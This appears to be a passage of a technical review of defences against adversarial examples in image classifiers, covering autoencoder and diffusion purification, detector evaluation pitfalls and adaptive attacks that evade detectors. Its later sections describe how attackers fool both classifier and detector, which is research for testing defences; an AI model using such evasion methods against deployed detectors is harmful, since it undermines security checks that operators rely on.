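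As the autoencoder's bottleneck narrowed, the ratio of adversarial to clean reconstruction error stayed roughly constant in hidden space but fell rapidly in pixel space. A small autoencoder rebuilds even clean pixels badly, which can hide the effect of an attack. For example, if an attack adds 5 to the error, the ratio is 2 when the clean error is 5 but only 1.05 when the clean error is 100. Hidden activations have a simpler structure, so a small autoencoder can still rebuild the clean ones well.

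The experiment supports using hidden layers when the autoencoder has to be small. It does not show that they are better when the defender can use a large one, since detection also worked in pixel space with enough capacity. The experiment also used a large, single-step attack on simple images, and a ratio of total errors does not measure how many individual images a detector would catch.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave 79.3% accuracy under fast gradient attacks with ε = 0.03 (pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). Adding an autoencoder on the pixels, with its loss measured in the hidden layers, raised accuracy to 79.8%. Placing the autoencoder in the hidden layers instead raised it to 81.8%. Lamb and colleagues predicted this order, but the differences are small and the attack is weak.

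Their MNIST results also cast doubt on how much the autoencoders contribute. Fortification raised accuracy under fast gradient attacks with ε = 0.3 from 96.4% to 98.0%. But Lamb and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial training reached 99.2% once they replaced ReLU throughout the network with leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through. In a test with attacks transferred from another network, adding the extra layers without either denoising loss raised accuracy from 93.8% to 97.0%, and adding them with both losses raised it to 97.8%, so the layers alone accounted for about four fifths of the gain.

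Accuracy on clean MNIST digits was almost unchanged, at 98.93% compared with 98.95% for adversarial training alone. With the extra layers but without the denoising losses, accuracy was slightly higher, at 99.17%.

### A larger gain on CIFAR-10, and checks for hidden gradients

Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019), in *State-Reification Networks*, tested the same kind of repair against PGD. They placed an autoencoder after every convolutional layer and added a second baseline with as many extra units but no denoising loss. All the networks had adversarial training. With ε = 0.03, or about 8 grey levels, their accuracies on attacked CIFAR-10 images in per cent were:

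| PGD steps | Plain network | Same-size network | With denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| 50 | 31.6 | 32.5 | 42.1 |
| 200 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 41.5 |

The extra units alone added about one point, so the denoising loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The improvement was much smaller on stronger classifiers. With a single denoising layer, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 37.9% to 39.2% on an 18-layer ResNet and from 43.3% to 44.1% on a wider 28-layer one. The gain on the weaker classifier might have been larger because of its architecture or because it had a different number of denoising layers. The paper does not report accuracy on clean images for these networks.

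Gains of this kind can be illusory, because a defence can make gradients so flat or noisy that an attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. This problem is called gradient masking, and Lamb and colleagues checked for it in both papers. In 2018, they found that PGD with no effective limit on ε reduced accuracy to zero on Fashion-MNIST. Had the attack failed, it would have been a sign of masking. They also found the defence about equally strong against attackers with and without access to the network. When gradients are masked, attacks made on a different network often work better than direct ones.

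In 2019, researchers attacked a network containing autoencoders in three ways, using 100 steps each time. The standard attack left accuracy at 40.1%, compared with 33.4% for a baseline of the same size. The second attack skipped the autoencoders when computing gradients, which helps an attacker when the autoencoders' gradients are useless. Here it made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 67.1%, so the gradients were useful to the attacker. The third attack switched off the network's random noise and lowered accuracy to 38.2%, so about 2 of the 6.7 points gained over the baseline came from the noise hindering the standard attack.

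The remaining gain of nearly 5 points passed these checks, but the attacks may still have been too weak. In a related test at ε = 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, accuracy was 9.6% with denoising and 8.4% without. An untargeted attack with a perturbation this large should reduce accuracy to nearly 0%. It failed to do so even without denoising, so the attack's settings are a more likely cause than the autoencoders.

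### Diffusion models

Diffusion models denoise pixels on a much larger scale. A network learns to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths from clean images. To purify an image, the defender adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the network to remove the noise in many small steps. As with a denoising autoencoder, each step moves the image towards more likely data. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much also destroys details that the classifier needs. The method trains only on clean images and works with an existing classifier, but purifying one image requires running a large network many times.

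*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255, and about 89% on clean images. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reported about 47% for the same method under a PGD attack, roughly a third lower than under AutoAttack. The PGD attack computed gradients through the purification steps more accurately and averaged them over repeated runs, because the random noise makes each run different.

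The lower figure is still far better than that of MagNet's reformer, which failed almost completely, and the method achieves it without adversarial training. It also shows that the randomness purification needs can be mistaken for robustness, much as noise inflated the result for Lamb and colleagues' network by about 2 points.

Pixel purification can also reduce accuracy on clean images more than a repair trained with the classifier. Li and colleagues compared their method with ADP, an earlier relative of diffusion purification that also learns to move images towards more likely ones. On clean CIFAR-10 images, ADP lowered VGG16's accuracy from 92.6% to 86.4%, while their method lowered it to 91.2%. Unlike ADP, their denoiser trains on the classifier's loss, so it can learn which details that classifier uses.

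### Recovering the label by attacking again

Morimoto and colleagues recover the original label without restoring the image. They take an image that a detector has flagged, attack it again to lower the probability of its current label, and stop when the label changes. They use the new label as their estimate of the original one.

The idea relies on most attacks stopping soon after they cross a decision boundary. In the two-pixel network from the introduction, the attack moved the image to (0.50, 0.55), where its label is B. A second attack, this time against label B, raises the first pixel and lowers the second. The label returns to A just past (0.525, 0.525), halfway back to the original. The new label has to be right because this network has only two classes, but with more classes the second attack could move the image into a third.

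Morimoto and colleagues tested seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 successful adversarial images for each combination. Attacking these images a second time recovered the correct label at least 91% of the time in every case, even for two attacks that use no gradients. One of these, LocalSearch, makes large changes to a few pixels. On CIFAR-10 it moved images by an average L2 distance of 5.8, but a second perturbation of about 0.03 corrected most of them. The second perturbation moved the images out of the wrong class's region, which the original class usually surrounds. It did not undo the first perturbation, since the two were almost perpendicular.

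Targeted attacks are harder to correct because they can push an image into a class that does not border the original one. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 labels that the method recovered with DeepFool as the second attack. The columns give the target class's rank in the classifier's predictions for the clean image, where the correct class ranks first.

| First attack | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
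|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 97 | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| BIM | 99 | 94 | 90 | 85 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 93 | 90 | 85 |
| JSMA | 100 | 89 | 82 | 76 |

The fast gradient sign method is usually the weakest of these attacks, but its images are the hardest to correct. It moves an image in a straight line until it reaches the target class. When the target was the fifth-ranked class, the average L2 distance was 9.2, compared with 0.4 for BIM. Other classes can then lie between the altered image and its original class.

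On untargeted attacks, the method did much better than purification with a denoising autoencoder like MagNet's reformer, which recovered 45% to 73% of the CIFAR-10 labels. But the comparison covers only attacked images, where changing the label is always right. On clean images, the reformer usually keeps the correct label, while the second attack continues until the label changes, so every correctly classified clean image that the detector flags becomes an error. With a false positive rate of 5%, that would lower clean accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

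None of these attacks was designed to evade the correction. An attacker who knew about it could push the image further into the wrong class, for example by raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, or choose a target class far from the original. The fast gradient results suggest that either change could work, though the perturbation would be larger and might be easier to detect.

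## Why results depend on training data and setup

Detection results can depend heavily on details of the test. In one comparison, a detector caught 94% of attacks computed on the classifier it protected, but only 3% when the same attacks were computed on a nearly identical network.

### The attack used in training

That comparison comes from Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. They ran eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. One detector ignores the hidden layers and passes 18 statistics of an image's local contrast to a support vector machine. They trained it on L∞ PGD images with ε between about 8 and 128 grey levels.

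On CIFAR-10, this detector flagged 7% of clean images. It caught 93% of L∞ PGD images at ε = 16 and 57% at ε = 8, but only 5% to 14% of PGD images limited by the L1 or L2 norm. Knowing that a detector was trained on PGD is therefore not enough to predict which PGD images it will catch. Perturbation size may also contribute to the gap between norms, because even the largest L2 perturbation, if spread evenly, would change each pixel value by only 2.3 grey levels, well below anything in the training set. Metzen and colleagues' detectors had shown similar gaps between norms and between perturbation sizes.

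In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to build a detector that depends less on which attack it was trained on. The detector computes 51 numbers from the image alone, of which 39 describe how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and 9 describe the image's frequency content. A small classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. One version uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The researchers trained each version on adversarial images from one source and tested it on the others. The sources were the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a published collection of adversarial ImageNet images.

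With XGBoost, accuracy was at least 99.5% when the training and test attacks matched. On other attacks, accuracy averaged between 92% and 98%, depending on the training attack, and AUROC averaged at least 99.4%. These averages include a mixed test set that contains the training attack, but including it appears to change them little. The accuracy of a competing detector that compares patterns of active ReLU units fell from about 98% to 85%.

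The two detectors lost accuracy in different ways. When Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network on the 51 numbers for Carlini-Wagner images and tested it on DAmageNet, its AUROC was 99.2% but its accuracy was 86.2%. The network still scored nearly all attacked images higher than clean ones, but the threshold it had learned was wrong for DAmageNet. Half the test images were clean, so if all the errors were of one type, the detector either missed 28% of attacks or flagged 28% of clean images. A better threshold would recover most of this loss. It would help the ReLU detector much less, because that detector's AUROC also fell, to about 84%.

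### The perturbation size

MagNet's detector trains only on clean images, so it can't overfit to a training attack. Its results in Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison still depended on perturbation size (ε). On CIFAR-10, it flagged 0.8% of clean images and caught 1% of fast gradient examples at ε = 8, 3% at ε = 16 and 100% at ε = 32. Testing only at ε = 32 would have hidden how few it caught at the smaller sizes.

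Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that a widely used test has this problem. The test, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), publicly ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and its best-known version uses CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Lorenz and colleagues attacked a 28-layer ResNet that had no adversarial training, then applied a simple detector that uses a Fourier transform to measure how strongly each spatial frequency appears in the image or in the classifier's feature maps. A logistic regression or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) then separates clean from attacked inputs. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) had used the same approach.

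The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for feature maps with logistic regression. The last column is the product of the two before it, which is the share of all attacked images that fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

| Attack | Fooled classifier | Missed by detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| AutoAttack, ε = 2/255 | 94 | 14 | 13 |
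| AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 | 56 | 30 | 17 |
| AutoAttack, ε = 0.5/255 | 23 | 41 | 9 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 46 | 46 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 47 | 47 |

The detector easily catches AutoAttack images at the usual perturbation size of 8/255, but it does little better than guessing on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images. AutoAttack is most successful at fooling the classifier without being detected at 1/255, because larger perturbations are easier to detect in the feature maps and smaller ones rarely fool the classifier. Even at 1/255, far fewer of its images succeed than DeepFool's. A high detection rate against AutoAttack at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that the detector works against attacks that make smaller changes.

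The argument is less convincing as a criticism of RobustBench itself, because the benchmark measures how well a classifier withstands attacks without a detector, and a large ε makes that test harder. Croce and colleagues also invite attacks designed for particular defences. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, repeats the objection that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect but still reports AutoAttack results because the benchmark remains important.

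Lorenz and colleagues also claim that attacks become easier to detect as resolution rises. On photographs of faces at ε = 8/255, the detector in the table missed 11% of AutoAttack images at 32 by 32 pixels, 3% at 64 by 64 and 1% at 128 by 128. But at higher resolution, an attacker can fool the classifier with smaller changes. At ε = 0.5/255, AutoAttack fooled the face classifier on 11%, 28% and 62% of images at the same three sizes. On ImageNet at 0.5/255, the detector missed 20%, 37% and 25%, so detection did not improve steadily. The claim holds for a fixed, fairly large ε, but does not clearly hold when an attacker uses the higher resolution to make smaller changes.

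### Attacks computed on another network

Most evaluations compute both the training and the test attacks on the classifier that the detector protects. *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* keeps the training attacks but computes the test attacks on other networks, as an attacker without access to the classifier would have to. The protected classifier is an 18-layer ResNet trained normally on CIFAR-10. The four test conditions combine two choices, whether the attack uses one network or two at once, and whether those networks had normal or adversarial training:

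- One normal network is a VGG16 or a 28-layer wide ResNet.
- Two normal networks are the VGG16 and the wide ResNet together.
- One adversarially trained network is another 18-layer ResNet.
- Two adversarially trained networks are again a VGG16 and a wide ResNet.

The table gives each detector's AUROC as a percentage, averaged over six versions of the detector, each trained on a different attack. SID, the sensitivity inconsistency detector, compares the classifier with a second classifier that has a different decision boundary.

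| Detector | Protected network | One normal | Two normal | One adv. trained | Two adv. trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 76.8 | 71.2 | 59.9 | 57.3 | 50.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.7 | 80.3 | 70.8 | 60.4 | 48.4 |
| SID | 89.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 58.0 | 54.8 |
| Reconstruction, protected network's activations | 92.1 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 66.7 | 52.9 |
| Reconstruction, another network's activations | 92.9 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 72.6 | 65.5 |

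The source network's training affects detection more than its architecture does. The Mahalanobis detector loses 7 points when the attack comes from a different architecture, but 27 when it comes from an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the protected one. With two adversarially trained networks, the detector does slightly worse than guessing. If adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary, attacks on such a network should lie closer to natural images, which would explain the drop.

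Another possibility is that many transferred attacks fail. An attack that doesn't change the classifier's answer may also produce fairly ordinary activations. AUROC does not measure how many test images fooled the classifier, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The last two rows test the paper's explanation that detectors rely too heavily on the protected classifier. Both methods reconstruct the image with a variational autoencoder trained on clean data, then measure how much a network's activations change between the image and its reconstruction. Taking those activations from a separate network (the 28-layer wide ResNet) helps in all four conditions, most of all with two adversarially trained sources. A 34-layer ResNet, an architecture that none of the attacks used, did about as well, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the wide ResNet having the same architecture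 as one of the networks used to make the attacks. With the wide ResNet's activations, the AUROC for attacks from normally trained networks is within a point of its value for attacks on the protected network. For attacks from adversarially trained networks, it is still 20 to 27 points lower, so changing the activations solves only part of the problem.

Changing ε in the training attacks can reverse which test condition is easy. For one version of the reconstruction detector trained on L∞ PGD, the AUROCs in per cent were:

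| Training ε | Protected network | One normal | Two normal | One adv. trained | Two adv. trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 82 | 60 | 83 | 75 | 87 |
| 4/255 | 87 | 76 | 95 | 75 | 86 |
| 6/255 | 92 | 85 | 96 | 76 | 77 |
| 8/255 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 71 | 57 |

A detector trained on perturbations of size ε = 8/255 performs best in tests on the protected network but worst on attacks from two adversarially trained networks. A possible reason is that the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the classifier's label for 64% of attacked images at 2/255 but only 39% at 8/255. A detector trained on large perturbations is therefore trained mostly on attacks whose wrong label survives reconstruction. Training on a mixture of sizes, with equal numbers of changed and unchanged labels, gave the best average AUROC, at 86%. Pooling all four sizes without this balance gave 83%.

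Which detector performs better can also depend on the attack. In tests on two published attacks designed for attackers without access to the classifier, the Mahalanobis detector scored 96% and SID 84% on one, while Mahalanobis scored 75% and SID 90% on the other.

Aldahdooh and colleagues found that a small difference between networks greatly changed detection rates. For CIFAR-10, they built a substitute classifier identical to the original except for one added dropout layer. On L∞ PGD with ε = 8, LID's detection rate fell from 94% for attacks on the original to 3% for attacks on the substitute. On DeepFool, it rose from 64% to 88%. Feature squeezing, which checks whether the classifier's probabilities change when the image has fewer colours or less fine detail, improved from 8% to 46% on the PGD attack.

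These changes probably reflect how far the attack moves the images into the wrong class. PGD on the original classifier moves them far past the decision boundary, where the label is stable and squeezing has little effect. The same attack on the substitute should leave them closer to the original classifier's boundary, so squeezing changes the probabilities more, while the LID values are less extreme than those the detector was trained to detect. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the changes for feature squeezing to how they calculated its threshold, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 38 points.

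### The layer

The best layer depends on what the detector measures. In *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, changes after reconstruction were usually most informative in the early and middle layers, whereas LID, the Mahalanobis detector and SID typically use late ones. Comparing all detectors at the same layer would favour those suited to that layer, even if they were no better in general.

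Hidden layers can improve detection on one dataset but not on another. Lorenz and colleagues tested detectors against AutoAttack at ε = 1/255. On 32-by-32 ImageNet images, their logistic regression missed 48% of attacks when it used pixel frequencies and 12% when it used feature-map frequencies. On CIFAR-10, their random forest missed 26% with pixel frequencies and 33% with feature-map frequencies.

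Choosing the layer by its test score also inflates the result. Suppose ten layers all have a true AUROC of 80%, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten measured values will average about 83%. Choosing the layer on separate validation images and then measuring it once on the test set removes this bias.

### Replacing the classifier

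A detector that reads activations learns what particular units do in one network. If the classifier is replaced, unit 37 of the new one is generally unrelated to unit 37 of the old one, even if both classifiers are equally accurate. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) studies what happens when an owner upgrades the classifier but wants to keep the detector.

Their detector condenses the activations at four depths into vectors of 128 numbers. A small network compares these vectors and returns a score. For a new classifier, GraphRectify freezes this scoring network and learns new layers that produce the vectors. It then corrects each new vector vₜ by looking at the vector vₛ that the old classifier produces for the same image:

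corrected vector = vₜ + 0.1 · tanh(R(vₜ, vₛ))

R is a small trained network. Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so scaling it by 0.1 means no number can change by more than 0.1. The old classifier has to keep running because it computes vₛ for every new image.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three replacements on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, using attacks aimed at the classifier and the detector together. The AUROCs in per cent, averaged over datasets, attacks and amounts of training data, were:

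| Replacement | Old detector unchanged | New detector | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 by ResNet34 | 44 | 86 | 88 |
| ResNet34 by ResNet18 | 31 | 88 | 90 |
| ResNet18 by MobileNetV2 | 14 | 78 | 85 |
| Average | 30 | 84 | 88 |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far interpret the values below 50% as a sign that the old ranking does not carry over to the new activations. However, mismatched activations alone would more naturally give values near 50%. The attacks may account for the rest of the drop, since each one also lowers the detector's score. An attacker can push the score below those of clean images even if it no longer indicates whether an image has been attacked. The average of 30% therefore doesn't show how well an unchanged detector would do against an attacker who is unaware of it.

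GraphRectify's advantage over a new detector in the table might also shrink if the new detector trained for longer. Training used at most 20 batches of 128 images per pass, and on CIFAR-10 the new detector had only five passes. It therefore saw at most 12,800 images, even when 42,000 were available, while GraphRectify started from a detector that had already trained for ten passes on the old classifier. With only 1% of the data, the new detector already did better than GraphRectify, at 79% against 76%.

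The attacks may also have been weaker against GraphRectify. The paper describes vₛ as detached, so gradients do not flow back through it. If the attacks used the same code, their gradients left out the effect that pixels have on GraphRectify's score through vₛ. The new detector does not have a detached term like this, so only GraphRectify would have benefited.

### The dataset

Results on MNIST poorly predict results on harder images. The table gives average results from Aldahdooh and colleagues for attacks computed on the protected classifier. The first number is the detection rate and the second is the false positive rate, both in per cent.

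| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | 53 / 2 | 46 / 4 | 49 / 9 | 31 / 2 |
| LID | 76 / 1 | 67 / 10 | 59 / 11 | 46 / 8 |
| Feature squeezing | 95 / 5 | 44 / 5 | 35 / 5 | 29 / 5 |
| MagNet's detector | 79 / 0.2 | 10 / 0.8 | 40 / 0.5 | 1 / 0.9 |
| NIC | 100 / 10 | 79 / 10 | 86 / 10 | 100 / 10 |

NIC (network invariant checking) fits a model of clean data to the activations of every layer and another to how predictions change from one layer to the next. It is the only detector here that does not get worse on Tiny-ImageNet. There it caught every image from all 17 attacks computed on the classifier, even when the changes to the image were very small, although on CIFAR-10 it caught only 44% of fast gradient examples at ε = 8. Because Tiny-ImageNet is the hardest dataset, the perfect score should be checked for an accidental difference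 between the clean and attacked images, such as how a program resized or stored them. In MNIST, for example, border pixels are almost always black in clean digits, so changes to those pixels can reveal an attack.

Two detectors that use image frequencies performed very differently against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Lorenz and colleagues' detector did about as well as guessing, while FeatureLens, which relies mainly on frequencies and brightness gradients, reached 99.7% accuracy. A higher confidence setting or larger images could explain the difference, but so could a trace left by image processing. To check for such a trace, an evaluator can run clean images through the whole attack program with ε set to zero. If the detector flags these images, it is responding to the program's processing rather than to the attack.

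### Which images count

Researchers often train detectors on part of the classifier's test set, because a classifier fits its training images unusually closely and their activations may differ from those of new images. A detector that learned "clean" from training images might flag new clean images because they are new. Aldahdooh and colleagues fitted the density detector and LID on 70% of the test images and evaluated them on the remaining 30%. This avoids direct overlap between the two sets of images, but they trained each detector on the same attack they tested it on, so the results are a best case.

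The local-contrast detector was trained on the whole test set, so no unseen test images remained for measuring its false positive rate, and some of the attacked images in the test were nearly identical to ones it had trained on. Its false positive rate of 0% on MNIST is therefore unreliable. GraphRectify's evaluation is better because it uses 70% of images for training, 10% for choosing the best version and 20% for the final test. The split also has to keep all versions of a photograph in the same part, because a detector trained on a photograph attacked at ε = 8 may recognise the same photograph attacked at ε = 16.

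Another choice is whether to count attacks that failed to fool the classifier. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacked images fool it, and a detector flags 270 of those and 140 of the other 700. Its detection rate is 90% if only successful attacks count and 41% if all do. The remaining 30 successful attacks, 3% of all attacked images, escape detection. Counting only successes shows what share of harmful images the detector catches, which matters in practice, but it doesn't show how rarely the attack worked.

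Testing a detector only on attacks that succeed can make it look better than it is. A weak attack succeeds mainly on images that were already close to the decision boundary. At ε = 0.5/255, AutoAttack fooled Lorenz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier on only 23% of images. If an evaluator compares those 23% with all clean images, a detector that responds to uncertain predictions could score above chance without responding to the perturbation. Comparing each successful attack with the clean version of the same photograph avoids this problem.

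The share of attacks in the test set changes some metrics but not others. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% has an accuracy of 90% whatever the share, but its F1 score is 0.94 if nine in ten images are attacks, 0.90 if half are, 0.64 if one in ten is and 0.02 if one in 1,000 is. The share of attacks in the training data shifts a detector's learned threshold and, in paired training, can change the image that a reconstruction network returns for ambiguous activations.

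### The metric

AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but it averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, including those nobody would accept in practice. The table shows the detection rate that each AUROC implies at three low false positive rates, assuming that clean and adversarial scores are normally distributed with the same spread. All figures are percentages.

| AUROC | At 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
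|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | 13 | 3 |
| 90 | 57 | 30 | 10 |
| 95 | 75 | 50 | 22 |
| 99 | 95 | 83 | 58 |

A detector with an AUROC of 95%, which many papers would present as a strong result, misses half of all attacks at a false positive rate of 1% if the scores for clean and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Real detectors can do worse. Lee and colleagues' last-layer score detected only 55% of SVHN images at a false positive rate of 5%, while its AUROC would imply 71% under the same assumption.

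Detection rates are hard to interpret when the false positive rate is not held fixed. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison, LID's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0% to 25%, depending on the attack used to fit it, so its average detection rate of 67% combines very strict and very loose thresholds. For some small PGD attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, the density detector classified every image as clean, giving a detection rate and a false positive rate of 0%. These rates do not show whether its scores could have separated attacked images from clean ones at a different threshold.

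GraphRectify ranked adversarial inputs above clean ones with an average AUROC of 88%, but its average classification accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 was 71%. If the two groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 79%.

### What a result needs to state

An evaluation of a detector should include the protected classifier and its clean accuracy, the layers the detector reads, and the attacks used to fit and to test the detector. For each attack, it should list the norm, ε or κ, the number of steps, and the network used to compute the attack. It should also include whether the attacker knew about the detector, the attack's success rate alongside the detection rate, and whether the detection rate includes failed attacks.

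The detection rate needs to be measured at a false positive rate set using separate clean images, with enough clean test images to check that rate. With 300 clean test images, one false alarm gives a rate of 0.33%, and no false alarms is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Supporting a claim of a 0.1% false positive rate takes several thousand clean images. In real traffic, the proportion of alarms that are genuine also depends on the expected share of attacks.

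A reconstruction network's results depend on its loss, its target images and the share of attacked images in its training set, so a report should state all three. The distance between a reconstruction and the clean original is hard to interpret without the distance between the attacked image and that original. At ε = 8/255, an attacked image differs from the original by at most about 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A slightly blurred reconstruction with an average error of 0.05 is therefore further from the original than the attacked image was, even if the classifier now labels it correctly. For purification, it is more useful to report the classifier's accuracy on reconstructions of attacked images and of clean images separately. For detection, the evaluator needs the reconstruction errors of both groups, because a large error can reveal an attacked image only if clean images usually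 have smaller errors.

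## Attackers who know the detector, and the limit on what detection can add

An attacker who knows about a detector can look for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Such images usually exist, and they are often barely further from the original than the ones the detector catches. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a standard for testing defences against such attackers. The designers fully specify the defence first, and the attacker can then exploit anything about it, subject only to the stated limits, such as ε. If the designers then change the defence, it needs a new adaptive attack, because an attack loses its value as a test once someone has tuned the defence to it, just as a test set does when someone tunes a model to it.

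The same paper recommends scoring a defence on each image by the best attack against that image, instead of averaging each attack over all images. Suppose one attack gets past a defence on half of the images and a second attack gets past it on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

### One more condition for the attacker to meet

An activation-based detector computes a score D(φ(x)), where D is often a small neural network. In that case the score, like the classification loss, is a differentiable function of the pixels, so an attacker can add it to the loss and search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Metzen and colleagues ran this kind of attack on their own detector, and Qin and colleagues ran one on capsule networks.

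The classifier and detector together also form a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". An attack has to move the image into a wrong class other than "adversarial". This is an ordinary attack on a slightly larger network, and there is no obvious reason why the larger network should lack adversarial examples when the original has them.

In the two-pixel network from the introduction, the clean image (0.55, 0.50) has activations (6, 4.5), and the label changes from A to B when the second pixel becomes brighter than the first. Suppose a detector flags any image whose second activation is above 5. It does not flag the clean image, but it flags the attacked image (0.50, 0.55), whose second activation is 6. However, the image (0.48, 0.49) has activations (4.7, 5), so it is labelled B and not flagged. The nearest wrongly labelled images are 0.035 from the clean image, and the nearest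 that also avoid the detector are 0.05 away, close to (0.50, 0.50).

The detector makes the attack about 40% larger but does not prevent it. To stop every attack within ε, the detector would have to flag every misclassified image within ε of the clean one, including those that no known attack produces.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven earlier papers, and none withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. They measured how many adversarial images each detector caught when their L2 attack did not account for the detector, and how much more the attack had to change the images when they adapted it to avoid detection.

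Two of the detectors learn from pixels. One retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, and the other is a separate network. On MNIST, the first caught 98.5% and the second 98% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector, but the adaptive attack evaded both on every image. On CIFAR-10, they flagged 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks.

The table gives the average L2 distance of successful attacks on the classifier alone and on the classifier with each detector.

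| Detector | Dataset | Classifier alone | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network on pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

On CIFAR-10, the two pixel-based detectors increased the distance by less than 5%.

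Hiding the detector's parameters barely helped. Carlini and Wagner gave half of the training data to the attacker and half to the defender, and each side trained its own extra-class detector. Attacks on the attacker's detector fooled the defender's 98% of the time, the same rate as for undefended classifiers. The average distance from the original images was 5.3, compared with 5.1 without the defence.

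Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of fast gradient and JSMA examples. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. The adaptive attack then evaded it completely. This required 34% more distortion, a larger increase than for the pixel-based detectors, but the changes were still too small to see. The test used the detector trained on fixed attacks, not the one Metzen and colleagues retrained against their own adaptive attack.

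Carlini and Wagner also explained why Hendrycks and Gimpel's main detector did so well on MNIST. The detector looks for unusually large values along the last principal components of the pixels, where clean images vary least. On MNIST, the last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. These components consist mostly of border pixels that are almost always black in clean digits, so an attack that brightens the border even slightly is easy to detect.

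The difference comes from how MNIST was made, and it disappeared when Carlini and Wagner repeated the analysis on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by leaving the last components unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner report that the first machine in Li and Li's chain of support vector machines caught 62% of unaware attacks on MNIST and flagged 37% of clean images. For the whole chain, they report false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, but they describe a chain that rejects an image if any machine rejects it. Li and Li's chain instead accepts an image as soon as one machine accepts it. That rule would give far fewer false alarms, but it would also let 38% of the MNIST attacks through at the first machine.

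Dropout uncertainty, the second score from Feinman and colleagues, performed best. It caught 75% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of its images. They traced the failure to the function they minimised, which gave gradient descent little useful guidance. With a better function, 98% of attacks succeeded, so the first result had made the detector look much stronger than it was.

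Dropout still made the attack harder, because an adversarial image has to work against many random versions of the network at once. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the original and adversarial images rose about fivefold, to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, although the changes to the images remained invisible.

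### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen recent defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although most had passed their designers' own adaptive tests.

*The Odds are Odd* detects attacks by adding random noise to an image and checking how much the logits change. The paper reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Minimal attacks stop so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the label, while PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident. The detector can pick up both effects, but an adversarial image does not have to be that close to the boundary or produce abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues made images whose logits resembled those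 of a clean image from another class, much as Sabour and colleagues had done with hidden layers. The detection rate fell to 17%, and to 0% once the attack also accounted for the noise.

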